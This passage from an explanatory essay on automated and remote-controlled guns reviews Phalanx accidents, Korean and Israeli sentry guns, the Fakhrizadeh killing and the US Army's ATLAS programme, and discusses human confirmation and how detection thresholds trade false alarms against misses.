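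The official account attributes the burst to a malfunction, which could mean a broken part or software that worked as written but classified chaff as a missile. The second would be more worrying, because every gun with the same software would have the same flaw. Either way, no sailor on the Jarrett chose that target. The crew's part was leaving the gun on automatic with a friendly battleship in its field of fire. The override was little use at that point, because the guns of that period fired 3,000 rounds a minute, or 50 a second.

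On 4 June 1996 the Japanese destroyer Yugiri shot down an American A-6E Intruder, a two-seat attack aircraft, during a naval exercise about 1,600 miles west of Hawaii. The plane was towing a two-metre target for the ship's Phalanx. Aviation Safety Network's *ASN Wikibase Occurrence # 57173*, which relies on press and unofficial reports, puts the plane at 340 knots and 700 feet, with the target 5.5 to 6 km behind. At that speed the target trailed the plane by a little over half a minute. Both airmen ejected, and the Yugiri picked them up. The Spokesman-Review reported that the pilot needed surgery for cuts to his face and the other man had only grazes.

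Japanese officials first suspected a fault in the gun, telling reporters that it was supposed to be programmed so that it couldn't shoot down the plane, The Virginian-Pilot reported in June. The official inquiry instead found in October that the gunnery officer had ordered fire before anyone had contacted the plane to confirm its position, and that the captain had failed to notice the mistake (*Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, The Virginian-Pilot, 1996).

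That makes the Yugiri a case of crew error rather than of a machine running out of control. A person gave the order, and the gun hit the wrong object. The gun had no safeguard against this mistake because it was built to hit low, fast aircraft approaching the ship, so the plane's safety depended on when the officer gave the order to fire. TWZ's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* notes that cameras fitted since then help crews tell friend from foe by eye.

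In May 1994 the Phalanx on USS Lake Erie, in port at Pearl Harbor, fired two live rounds in an accident unrelated to target recognition. Sailors were testing its firing circuit and had overlooked the rounds in the ammunition drive. The Navy believes the rounds landed in undeveloped hills, and its investigation found that the crew had not carried out the required inspections properly.

These cases alone don't give an accident rate, which would also require the number of hours crews have left the gun on automatic. They do suggest a danger to friendly ships near the line of fire, since the El Paso and the Jarrett each hit one that was not the target.

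### Combat since 2024

On 30 January 2024 a missile fired by the Houthis, the armed movement that controls much of Yemen, came within a nautical mile of the destroyer USS Gravely in the Red Sea before the ship's Phalanx shot it down. Ziezulewicz (2024), in *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely*, attributes this account to a senior defence official, who declined to explain why the ship used its last defence when it carries longer-range weapons. It is also unclear whether the gun was in automatic mode. The episode confirms that missiles sometimes reach the last layer of defence, where the crew have about six seconds to respond.

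*US Navy destroyer downs 12 drones, 4 missiles in Middle East* (Bahtic, 2026) reports the number of drones and missiles USS Spruance destroyed during a deployment that included fighting with Iran. The total is no evidence that Phalanx fired at any of them, because destroyers normally engage such targets with missiles at longer range.

### The same permission on a road

If the army at the checkpoint described earlier let its machine gun fire automatically at any vehicle that approached too fast, it would be applying the Phalanx test of speed and course to traffic.

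Soldiers on land are sometimes as short of time as a ship's crew. A car at 60 km/h takes 24 seconds to cover 400 metres, and a person on foot takes nearly five minutes. But if a driver with a bomb behaves normally until the last 100 metres and then accelerates to 60 km/h, the soldiers have about six seconds, as few as the crew of the Gravely had. Unlike a ship's crew, they can gain time by placing concrete blocks that force every car to slow down and weave.

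The other facts about the target do not apply here. Every car on that road has a driver, and probably passengers. A driver may be speeding because he is taking a sick child to hospital, his brakes have failed or he missed the sign in the dark, and a radar would measure the same speed and course as for an attacker. Raising the speed limit in the software would spare some of these people, but a bomber could then avoid the gun by driving more slowly. The test is useless for people on foot, since a farmer and an attacker walk at the same pace.

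Any gun can have an off switch, but the switch is valuable on a ship because the crew can often tell when automatic fire is reasonable. At those times they expect missiles, their own aircraft are elsewhere and no friendly ship is in the way. A checkpoint has no such periods while the road is open, because civilians may arrive at any minute.

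## Remote guns on the Korean and Israeli borders

South Korea and Israel have both built remote guns for borders that, unlike checkpoints, are supposed to have no civilian traffic. The official view is that anyone the guns detect there is probably an enemy. SIPRI's *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict, found only three models of these "robotic sentry weapons": the South Korean SGR-A1 and Super aEgis II, and the Israeli Sentry Tech. All three search for people on their own, but makers, journalists and researchers have disagreed since 2007 about which of them can also fire without a human operator.

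### The SGR-A1 and its password

South Korea began paying for the SGR-A1 in 2003, and Samsung Techwin, then Samsung's arms subsidiary, had prototypes in 2006. The gun was meant to relieve soldiers who watch the demilitarised zone (DMZ), a strip about 250 kilometres long and four wide that has separated the two Koreas since the armistice of 1953. According to Stilwell on the website We Are The Mighty, a company spokesman argued that human sentries fall asleep or lose concentration.

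The station weighs 117 kg and stands on a fixed post. *The South Korean Sentry* (Velez-Green, 2015) lists three low-light cameras, heat and motion detectors, and software that can spot a person two miles (3.2 km) away by day and one mile away at night. According to *A Robotic Sentry For Korea's Demilitarized Zone* (Kumagai, 2007), the software distinguishes humans from animals and other objects. The station carries a Daewoo K3 light machine gun with a range of about 800 metres, and the mount can also take a 40 mm grenade launcher.

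When the SGR-A1 detects a person, it broadcasts a demand for a password and uses speech recognition to check the answer. If the person doesn't give the correct password quickly, the station can sound an alarm, fire rubber bullets or fire its machine gun. An operator can interrupt at any point and talk to the person through the station's microphone and speaker. The software can also recognise a surrender if the person drops their weapon and raises their hands.

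Sentries have used passwords for centuries, and a password helps identify one of the three people at the checkpoint described earlier, the member of the friendly patrol, who should know it. But a wrong answer doesn't prove that someone is an enemy. A friend may forget the password, and neither the farmer nor the soldier who has come to surrender knows it. A person who is deaf, badly frightened or standing in a strong wind may also fail the test, whichever side he is on.

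The published ranges also raise doubts about how often such a gun would need to fire in a hurry. Someone who comes into view at 3.2 km must walk for nearly half an hour, another 2.4 km, before he is within the machine gun's range. At night he is seen at closer range, and the walk takes about ten minutes. Hills, trees and fog will often shorten these times, and an attacker can run or crawl. But an operator with even five minutes can do much more than a ship's crew with a missile six seconds away.

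### Who says the SGR-A1 could fire by itself

Velez-Green, then a researcher at the Center for a New American Security, a think tank in Washington, collected the evidence on both sides. He concluded from reliable reports that a human could veto the gun's decision to fire. He first cites Myung Ho Yoo, who led the Samsung team and said in 2007 that "the ultimate decision about shooting should be made by a human, not the robot". Velez-Green reads this as an admission that the robot could make the decision. The word "should" is weak evidence for that, because an engineer might equally use it to explain why he had left the ability out.

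A more direct report, by California Polytechnic State University for the US Navy's research office, describes two ways of firing, by a soldier or by the robot in a fully automatic mode. Velez-Green also cites the roboticist Ronald Arkin and several large news outlets, but nobody who had tested the gun. The news reports may well have drawn on one another.

Samsung Techwin denied that its robots could fire on their own. In 2007 the company told Popular Science that a person had to turn a key before pressing the fire button. Its spokesman Huh Kwang-hak said in 2010 that the robots "cannot automatically fire at detected foreign objects or figures". TribLive's *Militaries' growing use of ground robots raises ethics concerns* reports the company's position that a human in a remote bunker makes the decision. SIPRI agrees with Samsung, though it qualifies this with "reportedly", and adds that each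 robot needed at least an operator and a commander. Engadget also described human control in its report on a trial of two armed robots in the DMZ in 2010, saying that the machines alerted a command centre when they detected a trespasser.

Samsung had a motive to deny an automatic mode because the project had attracted bad publicity as a "killer robot". Velez-Green says that neither the company nor the government could have admitted to one. That may be true, but it means no denial could count as evidence against his view.

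The two sides may also be describing different versions of the gun. Samsung could have built a prototype with an automatic mode and locked or removed it before the trials. Experts cited by TribLive thought an operator could hack the robot to operate autonomously, and the manufacturer could presumably make the same change with an ordinary software update. The army most likely tested the gun with human confirmation required, and apparently nobody outside the project has shown what the software could do. The question is now mostly of historical interest, since SIPRI listed the SGR-A1 as already retired in 2017 and there is no public sign that South Korea has brought it back.

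### The Super aEgis II, and why its buyers wanted safeguards

The capabilities of the other South Korean gun, the Super aEgis II, are clearer because its maker, DoDAAM, described them openly. DoDAAM, which started out making flight simulators, completed the gun in 2010. The weapon is much heavier than the SGR-A1, with a 12.7 mm machine gun as standard and room for a grenade launcher or small anti-aircraft missiles. Army Guide's specification list, *Super aEgis II Robot*, includes "Manual/Autonomous Firing with Safety".

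According to SIPRI, DoDAAM designed the first version of its gun to carry out every step by itself, including questioning and warning people through a speech interface. Prospective buyers feared that it would make mistakes and asked for safeguards. DoDAAM then revised the system to offer three modes. In the first, the operator types a password to unlock the gun and then gives the command to fire. In the second, the gun acts by itself while an operator watches and can override it. In the third, nobody supervises it in real time. DoDAAM said that all its customers had chosen the first mode.

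This account relies on an interview that DoDAAM gave to a journalist in 2015. The history is believable because the company had no obvious reason to invent a story in which its customers distrusted its product. Its claim about what customers do with their guns is weaker, since a manufacturer doesn't necessarily know how an air base in the Gulf has currently set its software. Notably, the pressure for human confirmation came from the people who wanted to buy the gun, who would have had to live beside it and send their own patrols past it.

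Buyers could presumably also change their minds about the safety features, since StrategyPage (2020) reports that DoDAAM can modify most of them at a customer's request, so that the software fires after it detects somebody. StrategyPage also says it is unclear whether the gun has ever shot a person in automatic mode. IEEE Spectrum's *Do We Want Robot Warriors to Decide Who Lives or Dies?* describes a robot that detects and fires at people by itself up to three kilometres away. That figure probably applies only to detection, since the cameras can detect someone at three kilometres in daylight but StrategyPage puts the machine gun's effective range at two.

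According to SIPRI, all three sentry guns recognise people mainly by heat and movement, and cannot tell civilians from soldiers. The Super aEgis II can reportedly detect explosives under a person's outer clothing, which could be useful against a suicide bomber if the sensor works at a distance. DoDAAM was also working on software to recognise friends and enemies by their uniforms, but this would still fail with a soldier surrendering at a checkpoint, because he would be wearing an enemy uniform.

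The third mode is not safe just because somebody can always turn the gun off. *Warfare* (2026), a paper that sorts weapons by the human's part in them, considers a commander who switches on a sentry gun that engages anything moving in an area. The paper classes the gun as fully autonomous even though he can switch it off again, which seems right because the gun selects and engages its targets without him.

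### Whether the Korean guns were ever in the zone

Accounts of where the guns were deployed conflict as much as accounts of what they could do. Stilwell describes the SGR-A1 as deployed in the DMZ, and Velez-Green cites reports of several units operating there. SIPRI says that neither Korean gun was ever fielded in the DMZ, because the armistice prohibits weapons there, and that the army tried the SGR-A1 in Afghanistan and Iraq instead. Army Technology treats deployment of the Super aEgis II on the border as unconfirmed. IEEE Spectrum mentions reported tests in the DMZ.

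SIPRI is the most careful of these sources, but the armistice is not a good reason to be certain, because both Koreas have kept machine guns in guard posts inside the zone for decades. The sources may also disagree partly because some use "DMZ" loosely for the fences and posts along its southern edge.

In May 2020 North Korean soldiers fired a heavy machine gun and hit a South Korean guard post with four bullets. The South Koreans tried to answer with a remote-controlled 12.7 mm gun, which didn't fire. They then fired about 30 rounds from other weapons, and nobody was hurt. The South Korean military told reporters at the time that the remote-controlled gun's firing pin had broken. If so, an ordinary mechanical part had failed, and the operator was too far away to fix it. StrategyPage identifies the gun as a Super aEgis II and suggests that its sensors may have found no one to shoot at. This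 is doubtful, because it conflicts with the military's account and because StrategyPage also dates the gun's introduction to 2015, five years too late.

SIPRI reported exports of the Super aEgis II to Qatar and the United Arab Emirates, where it guards air bases and other important sites. Public information about the gun is old and doesn't show how many remain in use in 2026 or in which mode they operate.

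### Sentry Tech on the Gaza fence

Israel used its sentry guns much more than South Korea did. Rafael, a state-owned arms company, developed Sentry Tech from an ordinary remote weapon station, and the army began installing it along the Gaza fence in 2007. Soldiers call it Roeh-Yoreh ("sees-fires"). Each gun sat under a protective dome on a concrete pillbox, and the pillboxes were spaced a few hundred metres apart. The usual weapon was a 12.7 mm machine gun, which could cover a strip nearly 1,500 metres deep.

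The operator sat in a base behind the fence, and a fibre-optic cable carried the picture to her and her commands to the gun. Many of the soldiers who watched these borders were women of 19 or 20. An operator could also use radar, ground sensors, aircraft and the cameras of other towers, so unlike a CROWS gunner, she could view the target from more than one place. The gun could keep its aim on a person automatically, but it could not fire without the operator.

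In outline, a sensor or an observer first reported a person near the fence. The operator then took control of the station and found the person on her screen. According to SIPRI, she could warn him through a loudspeaker. She also needed authorisation to shoot to kill. Israeli sources called the approval process complex but said it could take less than two minutes. The dome then opened and exposed the gun, and the sight of it often made people turn back. The army said it used the guns mainly for warning shots.

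The two-minute procedure puts the army at little disadvantage at the fence, though it would be useless against a missile. Someone walking at 5 km/h covers about 170 metres in that time, and the strip is nearly 1,500 metres deep. The procedure could have taken several times longer and a single person on foot would still not have reached the fence.

According to press reports from 2007, the army eventually aimed for a "closed loop" in which the system would go from detection to firing without human intervention. Officers wanted to keep a person in the loop during at least the first phases because they feared tragic and politically damaging mistakes. There is no good public evidence that the army ever removed that person.

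Human operators shot people, dozens according to press accounts, and the first reported killing was in December 2008, during Israel's three-week war in Gaza. The total is hard to check because soldiers along the same fence also fired rifles and heavy machine guns, and a witness in a field would seldom know which weapon had hit someone nearby. The published accounts also omit how many of the people shot were armed, a figure needed to judge how well the approval procedure worked.

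### What happened to the guns on 7 October 2023

On the morning of 7 October 2023, Hamas, the armed group that governed Gaza, attacked across the fence with thousands of men. Three days later, Ronen Bergman and Patrick Kingsley reported in the New York Times that small drones had dropped explosives on the remote-controlled machine guns. Other drones hit surveillance towers and the cellular stations that carried the army's communications, so officers could no longer watch the border by camera. Gunmen then broke through the fence in many places and overran nearby bases. At the Nahal Oz base, they killed 15 unarmed women who worked as observers and abducted seven others.

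The attackers' targets were fixed pillboxes, and over the years anybody with binoculars could work out what ground each one covered and when its dome opened. A cheap drone could then succeed where a man with a rifle could not, because it came from above. The guns also depended on distant equipment and people. An undamaged gun was useless if its operator had lost the picture or her base was under attack, and a single strike on the communications could disable guns that the attackers hadn't touched.

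Letting the guns fire by themselves would have helped only if a gun was intact but had lost contact with its operator, not if drones had already destroyed it. It would also have endangered hostages within hours. The gunmen took about 250 of them back to Gaza, many through the same gaps in the fence, and a gun set to fire on everybody in the strip would have fired on them too, including Israeli children in the backs of pickup trucks.

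Designers have to decide in advance what a gun does when it loses contact with its operator. If it stops, an enemy can disarm it by cutting a cable, but if it keeps operating without the operator, an enemy or a technical fault can remove human confirmation by breaking the link. SIPRI cites Trophy, an Israeli system that shoots down rockets fired at vehicles, as an example of a system that stops. Published details suggest that it shuts down if it is on an uncrewed vehicle and loses contact with the operator. Stopping is the better choice for a gun aimed at people, but the army then needs soldiers close enough to take over. On 7 October there were too few soldiers near the fence, partly because of confidence in it.

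Under the ceasefire of October 2025, Israeli troops withdrew to a line inside Gaza, well beyond the old pillboxes. It is not publicly known how many of the Sentry Tech guns Israel has repaired or replaced.

### The killing of Mohsen Fakhrizadeh

A remote gun can also work over a very long link if the operation is short and the enemy doesn't know about it. On 27 November 2020, a machine gun in a parked pickup truck killed Mohsen Fakhrizadeh, the physicist who had led Iran's nuclear weapons research, as he drove to his country house east of Tehran. Iranian media first reported that a team of gunmen had carried out the attack. Ronen Bergman and Farnaz Fassihi gave a different account in the New York Times in September 2021, based on interviews with American, Israeli and Iranian officials. They reported that Israel's intelligence service had smuggled the gun into Iran in pieces, and that the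 man who fired it was in another country, more than 1,000 miles away. Israel has not officially acknowledged the killing.

Over the satellite link, it took 1.6 seconds for the camera picture to reach the gunner and for his command to return to the gun. A car at 30 km/h travels about 13 metres in that time, so a gunner who aimed at what he saw would have missed. Software reportedly corrected for the delay, the car's speed and the shaking of the truck as the gun fired. The attack lasted less than a minute and used about 15 rounds. Fakhrizadeh's wife, who was sitting beside him, was not hit.

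Iranian officials spoke of artificial intelligence, and a Revolutionary Guards commander said that the gun had zoomed in on the victim's face. In the newspaper's account, though, the team identified him themselves, using a camera in a second car to check who was driving. That car was parked further up the road as if it had broken down. The software aimed the gun, as it did on BAE Systems' boat.

Even so, the delay weakens human confirmation. Like automatic lead on CROWS, the correction can't allow for a sudden change, such as a passenger leaning across the driver or a child running into the road. The gunner approves the shot from an image that is already out of date, and he learns of any change too late to hold fire. The target's wife survived, which is evidence of accurate shooting and probably also of luck.

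The weapon was built for a single use, and the truck carried explosives to destroy it. Much of the weapon survived the blast, and the Iranians have the remains, which helped their investigators work out what had happened.

### A remote gun above a street in Hebron

In September 2022 the Israeli newspaper Haaretz reported that the army had put a remote-controlled station over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, a Palestinian city in the occupied West Bank where several hundred Israeli settlers live under military guard. Smart Shooter, an Israeli company best known for a rifle sight that locks on to a target and times the shot, made the station. The army called it a pilot project for dispersing crowds. It was meant to fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, and the army said it would not use live ammunition. That autumn, reporters found two similar guns above al-Aroub,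 a refugee camp south of Bethlehem.

In both places the tracking was automatic to some degree and a soldier decided when to fire. A sponge round to the chest usually leaves a bruise, so a mistake does less harm than with a machine gun, although a round to the head can blind or kill. Soldiers may also fire more readily because the harm is usually less severe. Installing the mount over a street is much harder than changing its ammunition later, which is one reason residents objected to the mount from the beginning.

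The army has said little about the results, and it is unclear whether the Hebron station is still active in 2026. Smart Shooter has found a larger market for its sights that help soldiers shoot down drones.

The people who pass below the gun on Shuhada Street live there, and the soldiers at the checkpoint know some of them by name.

### If everyone in the zone is a target

Velez-Green argues that the Korean DMZ is so heavily fortified that no civilians are in it, and that most North Korean refugees leave through China. Anybody within range of the gun can therefore reasonably be presumed a combatant, and Samsung's engineers programmed the SGR-A1 to treat every human in the zone as an enemy. Classifying a target as human would then be enough to identify it as an enemy, because the fence and the minefield keep civilians out. He thinks such a gun would do more harm than good on the border between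 the United States and Mexico, where nearly everybody who crosses is harmless.

SIPRI reports that some lawyers accept automatic fire in an area where it is reasonable to assume that there are no civilians and where the circumstances make the force proportionate. Others hold that it is unlawful anywhere for a system that cannot tell civilians from soldiers to fire automatically.

The argument has some force. The DMZ already contains many landmines, which explode without warning, even under someone trying to surrender, and can't be switched off remotely. A gun that broadcasts a warning in Korean and waits for a reply seems better than a mine. But that is a low standard, since most states have renounced anti-personnel mines because they kill civilians.

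The factual premise is also weaker than it sounds. A South Korean farming village, Daeseong-dong, lies inside the DMZ, and its fewer than 200 inhabitants grow rice under military escort. An army can keep its guns pointed away from one known village, but defectors are harder to exclude. According to StrategyPage, most of the people South Korea detects trying to cross are North Koreans seeking asylum, and a warning usually persuades them to identify themselves or turn round. On this account, the typical person in front of the gun is someone South Korea would want to let in. StrategyPage is not a strong source, but its account fits common sense, since an invading army would not cross one person at a time.

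A defector may not behave as the software's designers expect. In November 2017 a North Korean soldier, Oh Chong-song, ran across the line at Panmunjom, the meeting place inside the DMZ, while his own side shot at him. He was in enemy uniform and did not stop to raise his hands, because stopping would have killed him, so every cue that the Korean guns are said to use would have marked him as a threat. He was hit several times and collapsed beside a wall, and South Korean soldiers crawled out and dragged him to safety.

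The zone along the Gaza fence was closed only in the sense that the army had forbidden people to enter it. Where Gaza is six kilometres wide, a strip 1,500 metres deep takes up a quarter of the width, and much of that strip was farmland and grazing land. A shepherd follows his animals into it, and a family that has lost its income may go in to pick its crop anyway. The order serves as a warning, but disobeying it doesn't make them fighters, and the law of war presumes that a person is a civilian in case of doubt. This is clearest for children, since a boy of eight may not understand the loudspeaker or know where an unmarked line runs, and may freeze or run when he should raise his hands.

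Even if an army kept every civilian out of the zone, there would still be wounded soldiers in it. An enemy soldier hit by the first burst is still warm and may be moving, so a gun that detects heat and movement may well fire at him again. The law protects him once he is out of the fight, as it protects a soldier who surrenders, but he can't raise his arms if they are broken. A fence can't keep the wounded out, because they are wounded inside the zone, and a medic who goes to help them is another warm shape for the gun to detect.

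Velez-Green proposes that the operator switch the gun off if it makes a mistake. He admits that this might not save the first people the gun wrongly engages, but says it would prevent a massacre. To do this, the operator would have to recognise the mistake from a picture of somebody lying on the ground.

His best reason for accepting the risk is a mass attack. Operators have trouble controlling several guns at once, and Seoul is only about 35 miles from the DMZ. If thousands of soldiers were coming across, the defenders could lose their line while waiting for approval of each engagement. Most people in front of the guns would then be enemy combatants, and a commander would know this from many sources besides the cameras. The commander's position would be closer to that of a ship's crew expecting missiles. But this argument supports only a permission that an officer gives for a particular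 attack and withdraws afterwards, not a gun left ready for years to shoot whoever walks out of the trees. Even the temporary permission would leave the wounded as exposed as before. He also mentions snipers, against whom a split second can matter. But a sniper gives himself away by shooting, so a gun could return his fire without treating everyone else in the zone as hostile.

A rule that everyone in a zone is a target also weakens human confirmation as a safeguard on guns that require it. In November 2025 an Israeli drone killed two young brothers near Khan Younis, in southern Gaza. Their family said they had been gathering firewood. The army said two suspects had crossed the ceasefire line and approached its troops. This strike came from a drone rather than a sentry gun, and the public doesn't know what the operators could see. But if the orders make presence in the zone sufficient grounds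 to fire, an operator only has to confirm that somebody is there, which the software has already detected.

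## ATLAS and automatic target recognition for vehicle guns

The Korean and Israeli sentry guns cover zones where the army presumes that anyone inside is an enemy. A tank crew can't presume this, because it has to drive through villages. In February 2019 the US Army asked industry for software, called the Advanced Targeting and Lethality Automated System (ATLAS), to help vehicle crews find and sort targets. The Army said it did not intend to let the software fire, but many people who read the request thought it did.

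### A badly worded advertisement

Inside Defense reported that the notice invited companies to Fort Belvoir, Virginia, on 12 and 13 March. The Army wanted vehicles that could "acquire, identify, and engage targets" at least three times faster than crews could by hand. Readers could easily take "engage" to mean that the software would shoot. On 26 February, the news site Quartz published a story about "AI-powered killing machines".

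Two experts quoted in it disagreed. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley who campaigns against autonomous weapons, expected the United States to drop its limits on them "as soon as it's politically convenient to do so". Paul Scharre, a former Army Ranger at the Center for a New American Security, compared ATLAS to the blind-spot monitor in a car. He thought a faster search would give the gunner more time to decide. But he added that an enemy tank within range can probably shoot back, and a crew in that position may well use the saved seconds to fire sooner.

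Within hours of the notice going online, the head of the Pentagon's AI centre feared a "firestorm" of bad coverage, according to Quartz's *When is a killer robot tank not a killer robot tank?* Freedberg (2019), in *Fear & Loathing In AI*, blamed both the Army's poor English and loopholes in the Pentagon's policy. The Office of the Secretary of Defense then suggested changes, an official told Defense One (*US Military Changing 'Killing Machine' Robo-tank Program After Controversy*, 2019).

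The Army added a paragraph to the notice placing the programme under Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapons, which requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The Army also denied any change of policy and promised to check every use of machine learning against the department's legal and ethical standards. It did not specify in the paragraph which parts of the work the gunner would keep, and it left the demand for threefold speed in place. By October 2020 the Army had changed "Automated" in the programme's name to "Aided".

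### Sharkey's objection and the Army's answer

Noel Sharkey, a roboticist at the University of Sheffield and a spokesman for the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, told Army Technology that a human veto over the machine's proposals falls short of "meaningful human control", because the weapon picks the target and the person can only refuse. In his view, a person has to deliberate on the potential targets and determine that they are legitimate before every attack.

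ATLAS required human confirmation, so the "veto" here only means withholding approval. Sharkey's objection still applies, because the gunner starts from a target the software has already chosen. She may carefully examine the man it has marked but not look at the children behind him.

The Army doesn't seem to have answered Sharkey by name, but two of its engineers had described their safeguards in Breaking Defense's *ATLAS* (2019). Don Reago, who ran the Army's night-vision laboratory, said the software might report "a human who appears to be carrying a weapon", but the soldier would judge whether that person was hostile. The crew could switch ATLAS off, search for themselves, and add or delete objects on its list. Once the gun had turned, the gunner would look through the sight and decide. Bob Stephan, the project officer, added that the gun could not fire until a soldier pressed a palm switch.

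The palm switch addresses a different worry, that the gun might fire by itself. Russell feared that the Army could easily remove the approval step, and a motor could press the switch. The editable list and the look through the sight are better answers to Sharkey, since a gunner who uses both is making her own choice. But both take time, which the Army wanted to save. Suppose a crew needs 15 seconds for each target, and the gunner spends five of them looking through the sight. If the crew works three times faster, it has only five seconds for everything, so she can keep her full look only if the software finds the target and aims the gun instantly.

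Bruce Jette, then the Army's head of acquisition, imagined going further in Breaking Defense's *Army To Test ATLAS Robotic Gun* (2019). He described a system that proposes five targets, a person who approves all five, and a gun that then attacks them in sequence. The person would see an image of each target rather than a dot on a radar screen. ATLAS could not have worked this way without an automatic trigger. Russell replied that if a human authorises an attack on a whole group, the algorithm is making the recognition and firing decisions. This seems too strong if the person studies all five images, but fair if she only glances at them. The delay is also a problem. If the gun needs four seconds for each target, it reaches the fifth at least 16 seconds after the approval, and by then the crew may have climbed out to surrender.

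Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, welcomed the project because it would show how error-prone the algorithms were. He wanted a debate "informed by hard data and not supposition".

### Trials, and where the work stands

The public has seen little of that data. From August 2020, 44 soldiers tried ATLAS at Aberdeen Proving Ground in Maryland. A reporter from Breaking Defense (2020) attended and sat at a touchscreen that showed infrared video of the range, with close-ups of proposed targets down the left side. When he tapped one, a 50 mm cannon on an unmanned turret swung towards it. The system also chose the ammunition, either a burst of explosive shells for infantry or one armour-piercing round for a vehicle. The soldiers had not yet fired live rounds, because the Army first wanted their opinion of the controls.

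The close-ups showed dummies of enemy soldiers and vehicles, and one real pick-up truck. A pick-up in a war zone might carry a heavy machine gun, or it might belong to a civilian moving livestock.

On the Army video page *The Advanced Targeting and Lethality Aided System (ATLAS)*, Thompson (2020) claims that crews can engage three targets in the time they normally need for one. The Army had asked for the same threefold increase in speed in 2019. The page gives no timings or error counts, so the claim may be a goal rather than a result.

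In November 2022 the Army tested ATLAS on an M1 Abrams tank in California. Mozeyko (2023), in *Project Convergence 2022*, calls the setting "a realistic combat environment". The War Zone's *M1 Abrams Tank Tested With Artificial Intelligence Targeting System* identifies boxes on the tank as equipment for scoring hits by laser instead of live fire, and notes that the commander still had to select the targets. Neither account reports how often the software was right.

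The Army's more recent accounts use the term aided target recognition rather than ATLAS, and much of the work has moved to drones. *C5ISR Center research connects aided target recognition with small UAS* (Lafontaine, 2025) quotes a programme leader who said, more than six years after the call to industry, that the technology "has not yet been fielded". The Army has since tested it with an operational unit and planned a flight test in Arizona, according to ExecutiveGov's *Army C5ISR Center Tests Aided Target Recognition for Drones*.

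Work on target recognition for vehicles has continued. In December 2025 BAE Systems was preparing to show recognition software on the Bradley, the Army's current infantry fighting vehicle, though without a contract for it. Breaking Defense's *BAE to debut AI-powered target recognition on Bradley, AMPVs* (2025) also mentions a separate Army experiment in which the software identified one target. The general in charge hoped it would later distinguish between several.

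For the XM30, the Bradley's planned replacement, the Army wants sensors that find and track enemy drones in real time. *В США намерены расширить внедрение ИИ в боевые системы* (2026), from the Azerbaijani news agency Report, cites a study by GAO, the US congressional auditor, for this. Drones are an easier target to start with because nobody is aboard. Price may be an obstacle. Biometric Update reports that Army officials told GAO some proposed software licences would cost about $300,000 per vehicle per year. Soldiers at Fort Hood were to start training in autumn 2026 on XM30 prototypes and a new Abrams that reportedly has its own AI for identifying targets. Larger exercises are expected in spring 2027, according to Task & Purpose's *1st Cavalry Division soldiers will get the Army’s newest tank*.

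### Dahlgren's software and Kongsberg's guns

Engineers at the Navy's research centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, demonstrated the Automated Remote Engagement System in 2018 on an uncrewed boat on the Potomac (NSWC Dahlgren Division, 2021). It automated much of the sequence from finding a target to attacking it, beyond the operator's line of sight. It depended little on a data link, which makes the boat harder to jam. But an operator beyond line of sight has to approve targets over that link, and Dahlgren's account doesn't explain how much the operator approved.

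The centre then adapted the software for the Army's next combat vehicles, as a product named the Intelligent Tracker. It searches thermal and ordinary video from the turret's cameras. The engineers removed parts of the neural network and made its arithmetic less precise so that it could keep up with the incoming video on a small computer. These changes can reduce accuracy. Dahlgren reports that the first measurements "bode well" but gives no figures.

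Kongsberg, which makes CROWS, has agreed with Dahlgren to put the Navy's software on its remote weapon stations. Shephard Media's *Kongsberg works with USN to sharpen autonomous target recognition* quotes the aim as "autonomous target identification, recognition and engagement". Candidates for the software include CROWS and two guns for Marine Corps vehicles. The M153 of 2012 could aim and track but could not pick out a target, and the software would add that ability.

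"Identification" is misleading here because engineers who work with military cameras commonly use it for naming an exact type, such as a T-72 rather than just a tank. A machine that does this has still only classified the object. "Autonomous engagement" more strongly suggests firing without human confirmation, but the agreement covers a demonstration, and Shephard's report leaves open whether a person would approve each shot.

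### From labelled pictures to a box on the screen

Developers of recognition software first collect many images. People draw a box around each object of interest and label it, for instance "truck" or "person with weapon". During training, a neural network predicts boxes and labels for these images, and a program measures how far they are from the human ones and adjusts the network slightly to reduce the difference. After many rounds, the developers test the network on images they did not use in training.

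For each video frame, the finished detector produces a list of detections, each with a box, a class and a score between 0 and 1, such as "person with weapon, 0.83". The score measures only how well the pattern fits the class, though people naturally read 0.83 as an 83% chance of being right. Developers have to check separately whether about 83 in 100 such detections are correct, and the result for one set of images may not hold for another. Somebody then sets a threshold, and the operator sees only the boxes that score at least that much.

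Tracking connects the boxes over time. The software predicts where each object will be in the next frame and matches it to the closest suitable box. It might alert the operator only if an object appears in six frames out of ten, which filters out brief errors such as a flash of sunlight on a window. This helps much less with lasting errors. A spade that resembles a rifle in the first frame will probably resemble one in the tenth, because all ten frames show nearly the same view.

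### Where to set the threshold

A detector can report something that isn't a target (a false positive) or fail to report a target that is there (a miss). Raising the threshold for reporting a target reduces false positives but increases misses. The table uses invented figures for a test with 100 armed and 900 unarmed people.

| Threshold | Armed people found | Armed people missed | Unarmed people labelled "armed" | Share of alerts that are wrong |
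|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 60 | 40 | 5 | 8% |
| 0.7 | 80 | 20 | 27 | 25% |
| 0.5 | 92 | 8 | 90 | 49% |
| 0.3 | 98 | 2 | 270 | 73% |

The last column depends heavily on the share of people who are armed, which was one in ten in this test. If the army used the same detector on a road where one person in a thousand is armed, ten of every 10,000 people passing would be carrying a weapon. With the same error rates as in the test, a threshold of 0.7 would find eight of those ten but also flag 3% of everyone else, or about 300 people. About 97% of the alerts would then be wrong.

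The best threshold also depends on what happens after an alert. If the software only proposes targets, a false positive just makes the gunner look again, while a missed target may get the crew killed. A low threshold therefore makes sense, unless it produces so many alerts that the gunner stops checking them properly. If the gun fires automatically, a false positive can kill someone. Russell's fear that the Army could simply remove the approval step is therefore more serious than it sounds, because the gun would be acting on a list in which its designers had deliberately included doubtful cases, assuming a human would reject them.

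In April 2026 the Army asked industry for recognition tools for robots that clear paths through minefields and other obstacles. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that it wanted at least the current probability of detection (the share of real hazards found), no more false alarms than now, and much less work for the operator. Improving both error rates takes better sensors, better training images or a better network, because moving the detection threshold improves one rate but worsens the other.

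### Failures outside the training set

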